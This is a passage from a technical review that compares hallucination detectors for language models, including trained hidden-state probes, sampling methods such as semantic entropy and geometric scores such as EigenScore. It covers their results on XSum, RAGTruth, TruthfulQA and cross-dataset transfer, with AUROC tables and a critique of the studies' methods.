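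A longer answer also contains many claims but gets only one label. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) notes that even a single sentence can contain several facts, and that false ones can be scattered through a text. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An answer with a false claim is then labeled "hallucinated" even though most of its claims are usually correct.

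The false part of an answer can be very small. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) used Mistral-7B answers from RAGTruth in which people had marked the unsupported passages. In the test set, these passages average about 12 tokens and make up less than 6% of the text. A detector that averages hidden states over a whole answer mixes those few tokens with many supported ones.

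Sampling has a further problem with summaries, because there are many good ways to summarize the same article. Five one-sentence summaries of a report on a hospital closure might each mention a different detail: the closing date, the job losses, the union's response, the owner's debts or the nearest alternative. All five can be faithful, yet none entails another. Semantic entropy puts each summary in its own group and returns its maximum value. EigenScore also rises, because summaries with different meanings have different hidden states.

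This should affect SelfCheckGPT-NLI less. An entailment model classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Semantic entropy treats a neutral pair as two different meanings, while SelfCheckGPT-NLI counts only contradictions. A summary about job losses doesn't contradict one about the closing date, but a summary that says "300 jobs" contradicts one that says "30 jobs". SelfCheckGPT was also designed for longer text and was originally tested on biographies written by GPT-3.

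### XSum

XSum is a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Li and colleagues asked each model to summarize an article in one sentence, and had GPT-4o-mini label the result. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.677 | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.665 | 0.655 |
| MIND (here trained on correctness labels) | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
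| SAPLMA | 0.666 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.631 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.616 | 0.612 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.521 | 0.561 | 0.523 | 0.520 | 0.531 |
| EigenScore | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.545 | 0.501 | 0.521 |

No detector scores above 0.70 on any of the four models. A probe scores highest on three of them, but PRISM's average lead over SelfCheckGPT-NLI is only 0.024, compared with 0.083 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B.

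The test set for Llama-3.2-3B has only 200 summaries, so small differences in score could be due to chance. SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 0.700 (95% confidence interval 0.627 to 0.768) and PRISM scored 0.624 (0.550 to 0.701). SelfCheckGPT-NLI may be the best choice for this model, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. A test set of this size also implies only about 600 training summaries, roughly a tenth as many examples as the probes had on TriviaQA, so the probes might improve with more labels.

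Semantic entropy and EigenScore do no better than a useless score on summaries. OpenHalDet chooses each score's orientation on the test data, which would give a useless score an average of about 0.53 on 200 balanced summaries. Semantic entropy averages 0.531 and EigenScore 0.521. OpenHalDet's version of semantic entropy has the faults described earlier, including the missing length correction, so its result may not hold for a better version. But EigenScore also fails, and it uses neither semantic entropy's weights nor an entailment model. This fits the idea that the spread of sampled summaries mostly reflects differences in what they mention.

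The labels may account for part of the general decline. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to accept an answer that agrees with a reference answer and to reject one that fabricates facts. These instructions don't cover a faithful summary that focuses on a different point from the reference, so the judge could label it either way.

With Llama-3.1-8B, several detectors that use the main answer moved toward 0.5 by similar proportions, as random labelling errors would make them do. Perplexity, SAPLMA and PRISM each keep between 53% and 55% of the advantage over chance that they had on question answering, and SelfCheckGPT-NLI keeps 61%. Semantic entropy keeps only 17% and EigenScore 6%, so they must have an additional problem. (The proportions are much less regular with the other three models.)

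Label noise alone probably didn't halve the probes' advantage. Even if the question-answering labels were perfect, that would require, for example, that 20% of the summaries labelled as hallucinated were faithful and 25% of those labelled as correct were hallucinated. Summaries are probably also harder to score.

### The conflict over RAGTruth

These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth. The last column is from PARALLAX, and the others are from OpenHalDet:

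| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B (PARALLAX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.764 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | 0.802 | 0.620 | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.39 |
| MIND | 0.652 | 0.629 | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity or equivalent | 0.708 | 0.621 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.713 | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.513 | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.579 | Not listed |
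| EigenScore | 0.565 | 0.548 | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.50 |

SAPLMA is the only detector in OpenHalDet that exceeds 0.70 on all four models. Other probes are much less reliable. The benchmark's "SEP", a correctness probe, scores 0.745 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.514 with Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity, which needs no labels, averages 0.689, slightly above PRISM's 0.679.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call the benchmark unsolved. In their results table, however, PRISM scores 0.39, and the classifier trained on the variation in hidden states over ten completions scores 0.78. The table's "best artifact-free" row gives 0.57, and they don't explain why that row leaves out the 0.78.

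SAPLMA allows the most direct comparison because it was trained on correctness labels in both benchmarks. It scored 0.46 in PARALLAX, 0.24 below its lowest score in OpenHalDet. The two benchmarks tested different models on RAGTruth, since OpenHalDet's selected runs on Llama-3.3-70B left out that dataset. But model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because SAPLMA scored at least 0.75 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B in both benchmarks.

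Score orientation explains little of the gap. PARALLAX reports raw scores, and applying OpenHalDet's orientation rule would raise SAPLMA's result from 0.46 to 0.54, still 0.16 below SAPLMA's worst result in OpenHalDet.

**Compressed weights** are also an unlikely cause. Hussain and Kantarcioglu stored the models' weights with 4 bits per number, which makes hidden states less exact. But they did the same for HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 with the same model.

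**The size of the test** matters more, but it can't explain the whole difference. PARALLAX uses 500 RAGTruth answers, 153 in one class and 347 in the other. The paper's 80/20 split leaves about 100 for testing, and in 95% of tests that size, a useless score would have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.57 would therefore be hard to tell from chance, but one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would almost never score as low as 0.46.

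The training set is also small, with 400 answers for a method like DRIFT that has 49,164 inputs. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that results on RAGTruth were unstable even with all 400, while 20 training examples were enough for a stable score on HaluBench. More data might help on RAGTruth, although it is odd that a trained probe shows no sign of working.

**The authorship of the answers** is a better candidate. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as "live-generated", meaning that the model responds freely and people label the response afterwards. But RAGTruth's annotators labelled answers by six other models, not by Llama-3.3-70B, so the description can be read in two ways.

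Llama-3.3-70B may have only processed the older answers, not generated its own. The class sizes fit this reading if 153 is the number of hallucinated answers, since that would be 31% of the total and the hallucination rates of the six original models on RAGTruth's questions average about 29%. The sampling methods would then have the same handicap as on HaluBench, and perplexity would measure how improbable another model's text is under Llama-3.3-70B. Both could easily score near chance.

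This reading doesn't explain why the probes failed. Gupta and Buscaldi tested probes that use one model's hidden states to find hallucinations in another model's text. Even when the outside model was smaller, it could match or exceed the model that wrote the text at detecting where a hallucination starts. Pooling answers from six models would also have given the probes an easy cue, since identifying which model wrote an answer is enough to score about 0.72 on the question-answering part.

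In the other reading, Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and the researchers paired them with the old labels. Because the labels would then describe different texts, nearly every method, including the probes, would score close to 0.5. The 0.78 score might still occur because some prompts lead many models to hallucinate, and the variation among ten completions could help a classifier recognize those prompts. But the other probes should also have detected some of this pattern, so the explanation isn't fully satisfying. It is also a guess, which someone could check by looking at the stored answers.

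**The source of the labels** probably makes OpenHalDet's figures too high. RAGTruth's annotators marked individual unsupported passages, so one invented detail can make a long answer count as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini labeled each OpenHalDet answer as a whole and may have missed small unsupported details. The errors it caught would tend to be larger and easier to detect. A probe trained on its labels can also learn its regular mistakes, which then count as correct in the test.

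Hidden states carry information about RAGTruth's human labels. Gupta and Buscaldi trained a small neural network to classify each token of the Mistral-7B answers, using hidden states from ten selected attention and feed-forward modules. In the test set, 5.2% of the tokens continue a hallucinated passage. The network found 42% of these tokens and was right 49% of the time when it flagged one, which is far better than chance. Some of this performance may come from learning that names and numbers are wrong more often than other words, and the test set contains only 57 hallucinated passages.

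In the earlier *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found the same for grounded tasks more generally. They marked hallucinated passages in the output of three such tasks and trained probes on each. On data from the same task, the probes detected hallucinations reliably at many layers and reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4. By contrast, DRIFT's accuracy on HaluBench kept rising until 85% of the way through the model's layers. One possible reason is that comparing a text with a source takes less processing than recalling whether a fact is true, but neither study tested this.

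PARALLAX's near-chance results for probes thus more likely reflect its set-up than a limit of probes themselves. SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet is the better estimate, though probably an optimistic one, for an operator who wants to monitor a model's own document-based answers. Training-free geometric scores are of little use here. EigenScore averages 0.55 over the four OpenHalDet models, and the single-pass D-Score reached 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth's summaries.

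### Long answers without a source

Long answers from a model's own knowledge contain many claims, each of which may be right or wrong. In a pilot experiment, *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) had Llama-3-8B write a long answer to each of 200 prompts from LongFact, a dataset that covers 38 subject areas. A model then split the answers into single claims. Neither the probability nor the entropy of a claim's tokens predicted whether the claim was correct any better than guessing.

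Perplexity does much better on TriviaQA, where it is one of the best detectors. This is probably because a short answer consists almost entirely of the fact in question, while the probability of a long answer also depends on what the model mentions next and how it phrases it. The claim that a bridge opened in 1932 can have low probability because the model could equally well have described the river, whether or not the date is correct.

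The LongFact experiment tested only the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a signal in the hidden states. Han and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each claim in a long answer separately, and tested them on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes need only one answer and performed about as well as methods that need several. Both results can hold if the hidden states contain information about a claim's truth that the token probabilities lack.

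Sampling methods can also score individual facts instead of whole sentences or answers. *FactSelfCheck* does this by extracting a knowledge graph, a set of simple facts that each link one thing to another, from each sampled answer. At the sentence level it performs about as well as the leading sampling methods, and it also indicates which fact in the sentence is doubtful. It uses only text, so it works on closed models.

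Gupta and Buscaldi tried to locate errors even more precisely, by detecting the first token of each hallucinated passage. They tested several classifiers on answers by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Of the 10,985 test tokens, 265 start such a passage. A simple network that classifies each token separately reached an AUROC of 0.900, while a larger one based on the language model BERT, which uses the whole sequence, reached 0.895.

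Despite those strong figures, most of the simple network's flags are false because first tokens are so rare. It finds 39% of them, or about 103, and raises some 220 false flags. The BERT-based network flags fewer tokens, finding 23%, or about 61, with roughly 52 false flags. An older method that uses attention patterns has a higher AUROC than either, at 0.931.

The proportion of hallucinated text also affects how to read such results. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the simple network got an F1 score of 0.80 for tokens that continue a hallucinated passage. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, and 1 is perfect.) But 57% of the test tokens belong to that class, so flagging every token would score 0.73. The same network's F1 of 0.46 on the RAGTruth answers is a stronger result, although lower, because flagging everything there would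 score only 0.10.

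## Why a trained probe can find what a spread statistic misses

Probes and training-free geometric scores use the same hidden states, but probes have detected more errors in most tests so far. This is partly because they measure different geometric properties. The hidden states of wrong answers may lie in a different place from those of right answers, or they may spread more widely. A log-determinant mainly measures spread, while a linear probe measures position along one direction, which it needs labels to learn.

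### Two clouds of points

Suppose a hidden state had two entries instead of several thousand. A right answer produces four hidden states, at (−4, −2), (−4, 2), (−2, −2) and (−2, 2). A wrong answer produces another four, at (2, −2), (2, 2), (4, −2) and (4, 2). The first cloud has its mean at (−3, 0) and the second at (3, 0), but both have the same covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ln\det\Sigma=\ln 4\approx1.39.$$

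A score based on this log-determinant gives both answers 1.39, so it can't tell them apart. A probe with the weights $w=(1,0)$ outputs the first entry, which is negative for every point of the right answer and positive for every point of the wrong one, so the vertical axis separates the two clouds.

Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore with an entropy formula that has the same property. For a normal distribution, the formula contains the covariance but not the mean, so shifting every point by the same amount doesn't change the entropy.

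The LLM-Check hidden score is a little different because Sriramanan and colleagues don't subtract the mean. It measures the token vectors from the origin, so it can react if a cloud moves further out. In the example, the uncentered version of the log-determinant is $\ln(10\times4)\approx3.69$ for both clouds. If the wrong answer's mean moved from (3, 0) to (5, 0), its value would rise to $\ln(26\times4)\approx4.64$. But the score is blind to rotation. If a matrix $Q$ rotates all of an answer's hidden states, then

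$$(QH)^{\top}(QH)=H^{\top}H,$$

and the score stays the same. It depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. If right and wrong answers differ along one particular direction out of 4,096, the formula has no way to single that direction out.

In the reverse case, a right answer has its four points at (±1, ±1) and a wrong answer has its four at (±3, ±3), so both means are at the origin. The log-determinants are 0 and $\ln 81\approx4.39$, and a spread score separates the answers easily. A linear probe fails because, whatever direction it uses, each cloud's projections are symmetric around zero, so a point from the wrong answer outranks one from the right answer exactly half the time. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues is also meant to detect a difference in spread.

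*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from hidden states, proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different means. This result covers the usual convex loss functions. AUROC can still be above 0.5 when the means are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For example, if every right answer scores 0 and four wrong answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

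A nonlinear probe can use spread too. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomials, showing that a quadratic classifier has no usable signal if the classes match in both their means and their second moments, which include the variances. In the reverse case, the second moments differ, and the quadratic score $x^2+y^2$ is 2 for every right point and 18 for every wrong one.

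Researchers can also feed spread measurements to a trained classifier, so whether a detector uses position or spread is separate from whether it uses labels. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion* (2026) trains its classifier on three measurements at each generated token. These are the token entropy and two measures of variation in the hidden states, one of them a covariance determinant. The paper argues that detectors lose patterns across the sequence of tokens in an answer when they keep only the last token's state or an average over tokens.

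### How much of the signal is a difference in means

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much of a probe's success a difference in means can explain. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B prewritten right and wrong answers from three datasets: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), a collection of information-seeking conversations. They kept the last token's hidden state from each text and scored it with five-fold cross-validation.

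If $\mu_0$ is the mean hidden state of the right answers and $\mu_1$ that of the wrong ones, the mean shift is $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$. The simplest detector projects a hidden state $h$ onto it, giving the score $\delta^{\top}h$. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean shift | 0.834 |
| Mean shift plus four other directions | 0.891 |
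| Linear discriminant analysis with a stabilized covariance estimate | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, unregularized | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, regularized | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

(Regularization penalizes large weights, which keeps a probe with thousands of inputs from fitting noise.)

The *LEACE* theorem predicts the fall to 0.499 on any data, so the fall isn't direct evidence that the signal is a mean shift, although Lee and colleagues treat it as such. Removing $\delta$ makes the class means equal, which leaves a linear classifier with nothing to learn. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already explained this link between mean differences and erasure. The AUROC would have dropped to about 0.5 even if wrong answers had spread ten times as widely as right ones, because logistic regression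 would not have detected the difference in spread.

The neural network is better evidence because it could have used a difference in spread, yet it scored within 0.002 of regularized logistic regression in all nine cases. So a straight boundary seems to be enough for these hidden states.

Lee and colleagues also compare the covariance eigenvalues of the two classes on TruthfulQA. They find correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 among the 20 largest and conclude that the classes don't differ in covariance. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every eigenvalue were twice as large for wrong answers, the correlation would be 1, but the log-determinant over those 20 directions would be higher by $20\ln2\approx13.9$.

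A bigger limitation of this evidence is that the study's clouds contain one point per answer, so their spread measures how much answers differ from one another. The hidden score measures the spread of the tokens within a single answer. Tokens could be more spread out within each wrong answer than within right ones, even if wrong answers as a group were no more spread out than right answers. The study therefore doesn't rule out the signal that LLM-Check looks for.

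A probe needs more than the mean shift partly because an entry of the hidden state can be useless alone and still improve detection by cancelling noise in another entry. Suppose the first entry is one standard deviation higher, on average, for wrong answers, and the second has the same average in both classes. The two have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. If the values are normally distributed, the first entry alone has an AUROC of 0.76 and the second 0.50. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first removes most of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

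Linear discriminant analysis finds such combinations with the weights

$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. In the study, it closes 73% of the gap between the projection's 0.834 and the regularized probe's 0.952. So the probe does use the shape of the clouds, even where that shape is the same for right and wrong answers.

Labels matter because the mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a classifier restricted to the five directions with the most variance reached 0.795, while one restricted to five directions chosen using labels reached 0.926.

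### Could the shift come from the writing?

A difference in style between the prewritten right and wrong answers would produce a mean shift, as would a difference in truth. Lee and colleagues found that answer length has an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, which rules it out as the main cue. They also point out that the shift appears in all three models, but this is weak evidence against a style effect because all three read the same texts. Unlike PARALLAX, the study has no control based on word choice.

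An intervention gives some evidence that the direction $\delta$ affects the model's answers. Adding multiples of $\delta$ to Qwen's hidden state at layer 18 changed its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by 5.8 percentage points over the full range. The two extremes fell outside the 32.1% to 34.2% range for ten random directions. Moving along the trained probe's own weight direction barely changed accuracy, so the best direction for detecting errors isn't the best one for changing accuracy. This was a pilot with one model and one dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about the sign of $\delta$, defining it as pointing toward hallucinated answers but describing its addition as moving away from them.

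A leak between training and test data may also have raised the TruthfulQA scores. The 4,135 examples come to about five for each of the dataset's 817 questions, and the paper mentions balancing the folds by label but not keeping all of a question's answers in the same fold.

### The training-free scores in the same study

The study's main comparison makes the training-free methods look very weak. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

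| Detector | Correctness labels | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | No | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| Confidence stated in words | No | 0.618 | 0.768 | 0.541 | 0.642 |
| DoLa (contrast between layers' outputs) | No | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.579 | 0.580 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.559 | 0.594 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
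| Token entropy | No | 0.576 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.529 |
| LLM-Check | No | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | Yes | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | Yes | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

LLM-Check's row looks wrong because all three averages are 0.500. A useless score should land a little above or below 0.5 by chance. With balanced classes and test sets of these sizes, all three averages would round to 0.500 only about one time in a thousand. A score that is the same for every answer would give exactly 0.500, because ties count as half.

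The likely cause is the stored data. Lee and colleagues say they ran all the methods in the table on the same extracted hidden states, and that they extracted these at the last token. The hidden score needs the states of every token. With only one token, the original formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{HS}=\log\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

which measures the length of one vector and nothing about spread. Even this would vary between answers. But some versions of the score subtract the mean first, as *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* does. The covariance of a single vector is then zero, and every answer gets the same value. LLM-Check's stronger attention score isn't available from stored hidden states either, since it needs the attention weights.

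This explanation is an inference. Perplexity and self-evaluation also need more than the last token's hidden state, so the researchers must have made extra runs for them, and they may have made one for LLM-Check too. Someone with the code could settle the question by checking whether LLM-Check's scores vary at all.

The hidden score can work on prewritten text when it has every token's state, as in Yeats and colleagues' multiplication test. But when Sriramanan and colleagues tested their own method with Llama-2 on 500 examples from a set in which a language model had inserted errors into correct text, the hidden score reached only 0.514. The attention score reached 0.696, and an entropy score based on the most uncertain stretch of text reached 0.770. A proper run in the mean-shift study might therefore also have scored close to 0.5, but the study's 0.500 isn't evidence of that.

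INSIDE's AUROC of 0.565 is also hard to interpret. Its main component, EigenScore, compares several sampled answers, and Li and colleagues' implementation returns an invalid score if it has fewer than two. If the study had sampled answers to each question, the AUROC on these pairs would have been about 0.5, as explained earlier. The higher figure suggests that the researchers instead computed something from the supplied text.

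One spread statistic can do badly where another does well. Yeats and colleagues also computed matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the token states spread over the available directions. On repetitive answers that contradict themselves, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00, while the hidden score, computed from the same matrix, had 0.03.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.50–0.66 supports only the claim that trained probes are much better than perplexity or self-evaluation at sorting these prewritten answers. The table doesn't contain a sound test of position against spread.

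### The same direction on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to prewritten answers, and their small experiment on a model's own answers supports that limit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on prewritten answers, but when they applied the mean shift from those answers to the model's own, the AUROC was 0.477. On a test of this size, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.477 cannot be distinguished from chance.

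The mean shift of the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the original shift (cosine −0.095). The study also found nearly perpendicular shifts between its datasets, and suggests that different datasets contain different types of hallucination. That explanation is harder to apply here, because the questions came from the same dataset. Changing who wrote the answers was apparently enough to change the direction. This would make sense if much of the original shift reflected how the dataset's right and wrong answers were worded, though a model may also process its own text differently.

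The 0.477 means that an operator can't train a probe on prewritten pairs and assume it will work on what the model writes. Probes can still work on generated answers, since Li and colleagues got 0.769 by training SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to TruthfulQA questions.

### Uncertainty, error and confident mistakes

A probe trained on correctness labels could succeed by learning to detect uncertainty, since models are wrong more often when they are unsure. It would then miss the same confident errors that sampling misses. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the signals for uncertainty and correctness inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

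The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable thing. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy over the four options. They labeled answers in the lowest quarter of entropy confident and those in the highest quarter uncertain, and left out the rest.

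They then looked for features that were more active in one group of answers than in another:

| Type of feature | More active in | Than in | Number in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Uncertain right answers | Confident right answers | 700 |
| Incorrectness | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers | 255 |
| Mixed | Both of the groups above | Confident right answers | 102 |

Switching off a single uncertainty feature cut Llama's accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points, while switching off an incorrectness feature changed it by only 0.03 points on average. Switching off 55 selected mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21.

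Classifiers trained on the incorrectness features stayed near chance at predicting whether an answer was right. A classifier using just three mixed features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, so the internal features that best predicted errors in this test also tracked uncertainty. The entropy of the model's output, which measures uncertainty directly and needs no training, did slightly better at 0.805.

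The incorrectness features may not be a real category. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became mixed. They also tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If they tested 10,000, chance alone would make about 250 look more active in confident wrong answers, close to the 255 they found.

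This is discouraging for anyone hoping a probe will catch confident errors, but it isn't decisive, because the study covers only multiple-choice questions and models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Its classifiers also used selected features, whereas an ordinary probe uses the whole hidden state and can combine weak signals. In Li and colleagues' results, SAPLMA beat perplexity by 0.15 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. This suggests the probe found something besides low confidence, although it may have learned which kinds of question tend to mislead the model.

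EigenScore, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping extreme values in the hidden states near the top of the model, on the theory that these values make the model overconfident. They cap any value in the top or bottom 0.2% of the values stored from 3,000 earlier tokens. This should make the samples vary more when the model doesn't know the answer.

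A direct test would use only the questions on which all the samples have the same meaning. Discrete semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. If a probe trained on other questions scores clearly above 0.5 on these, it is detecting errors that disagreement between samples can't reveal.

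## Moving to a new dataset: transfer and the labels a probe needs

Training-free scores have no weights to overfit, so they might transfer better to new kinds of question than a probe, which can learn features that separate right from wrong answers only in its training set. Published tests partly support this for semantic entropy, which often matches or beats a probe trained on another dataset, but they offer little support for geometric scores. None of the transfer studies discussed here includes EigenScore or the LLM-Check hidden score, and the closest substitute, LLM-Check's attention score, usually does worse than transferred probes.

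### The drop and the level

An operator needs to know how well a detector scores on the new dataset, although papers on transfer often emphasize how far the score drops. A probe that falls from 0.90 on its home dataset to 0.75 on a new one is still a much better detector on the new data than a geometric score that gets 0.56 on both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, published enough figures to compare the two. They trained three kinds of probe on each of four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) and tested each probe on the other three. Their own ICR Probe takes one number per layer, which measures how closely the change in the hidden states follows the model's attention pattern. These are the average AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google. For the probes, the last column is the home score minus the reported average drop:

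| Detector | Home dataset | Average drop | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA | 0.781 | 0.102 | 0.679 |
| SEP | 0.676 | 0.117 | 0.559 |
| Semantic entropy | No training | None | 0.763 |
| LLM-Check attention score | No training | None | 0.570 |

SAPLMA loses a third of its advantage over chance when transferred, but still ends 0.11 above the attention score. The SEP ends slightly below the attention score, so an untrained score can beat a transferred probe if the probe was already weak before transfer. Semantic entropy beats all three transferred probes, though it needs several sampled answers.

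The ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA was measured in the paper that introduced the probe. In OpenHalDet, the ICR Probe averaged only 0.607 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, far below SAPLMA, so the lead may not hold elsewhere.

For two other models, the paper gives the ICR Probe's result for every pair of datasets. The fourth column here averages the three probes trained on other datasets:

| Model | Test set | Probe trained on it | Probes trained elsewhere | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
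|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.735 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.763 | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.672 |
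| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.596 | 0.721 | 0.701 |

At home, the probe beats semantic entropy in all eight rows. After transfer, it is about level with semantic entropy on three of the Qwen test sets and behind on the Llama ones. TriviaQA is the worst case. With both models, every transferred probe scores below perplexity there, so an operator with trivia questions would do better to use the token probabilities than a probe from another dataset. The lowest single result is 0.566, for a probe that moved from SQuAD to TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B. (The paper's text incorrectly says that all the values exceed 0.6.)

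LLM-Check's attention score is between 0.52 and 0.57 in these eight cases, and all 24 transferred probes beat it. This is the best available evidence on the claim that geometric scores generalize better, and it goes against it. The evidence is indirect, however, because the attention score uses attention weights, not hidden states.

Some of the transfers were also easier than they look, because HaluEval's question-answering part takes its questions from HotpotQA. A probe moved between those two datasets is tested on much the same kind of question it was trained on. Individual transferred probes beat semantic entropy in 8 of the 24 cases, and four of those eight are transfers between HaluEval and HotpotQA.

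### Near and distant datasets

The SEP was designed partly to solve the transfer problem. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues compared SEPs with probes trained on correctness labels, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. On the training task, the two kinds of probe differed on average by at most 3 AUROC points in either direction. On other tasks, the SEPs led by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model and answer length. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples outperformed both.

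They suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which is useless when the subjects change. A probe for the model's own uncertainty should be less tied to one dataset. The SEPs' largest gain was on BioASQ, which has many yes-no questions. Such questions tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so the SEPs may have gained partly by recognizing the format.

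Later studies found the opposite ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the SEP dropped further than SAPLMA and ended 0.12 lower. Their SEP may be a weak version, because it was already 0.10 behind SAPLMA on the data it was trained on, while Kossen and colleagues found the two nearly tied. Zhang and colleagues describe it as predicting entropy before the model generates the answer, so it would have no information about the answer itself.

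*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues) tested transfer over 20 pairs of datasets, drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of Wikidata questions about the countries of cities, players' dates of birth and film casts. Its probe, CLAP, reads the hidden states of all layers together. On new datasets, CLAP's AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than the SEP's in relative terms, but only 1% to 6% higher than an ordinary last-layer correctness probe's. This implies that the ordinary probe also beat the SEP, by roughly 12% to 38%.

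A 45% gain over a working detector is hard to achieve. If the SEP had been at chance, CLAP would have needed an AUROC of about 0.73, so either CLAP transferred well on average or the SEP was below chance. The film questions could explain a below-chance score. A film has many actors, so a model that knows the cast well may name a different one in each sample. Correct answers would then have high entropy, and both the SEP and semantic entropy itself would flag them as hallucinations.

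Relative gains can also hide how low the level is. For Llama-7B, Suresh and colleagues give some absolute figures:

| Probe | TriviaQA, at home | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions, at home | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, two layers of attention | 0.820 | 0.574 | 0.866 | 0.558 |
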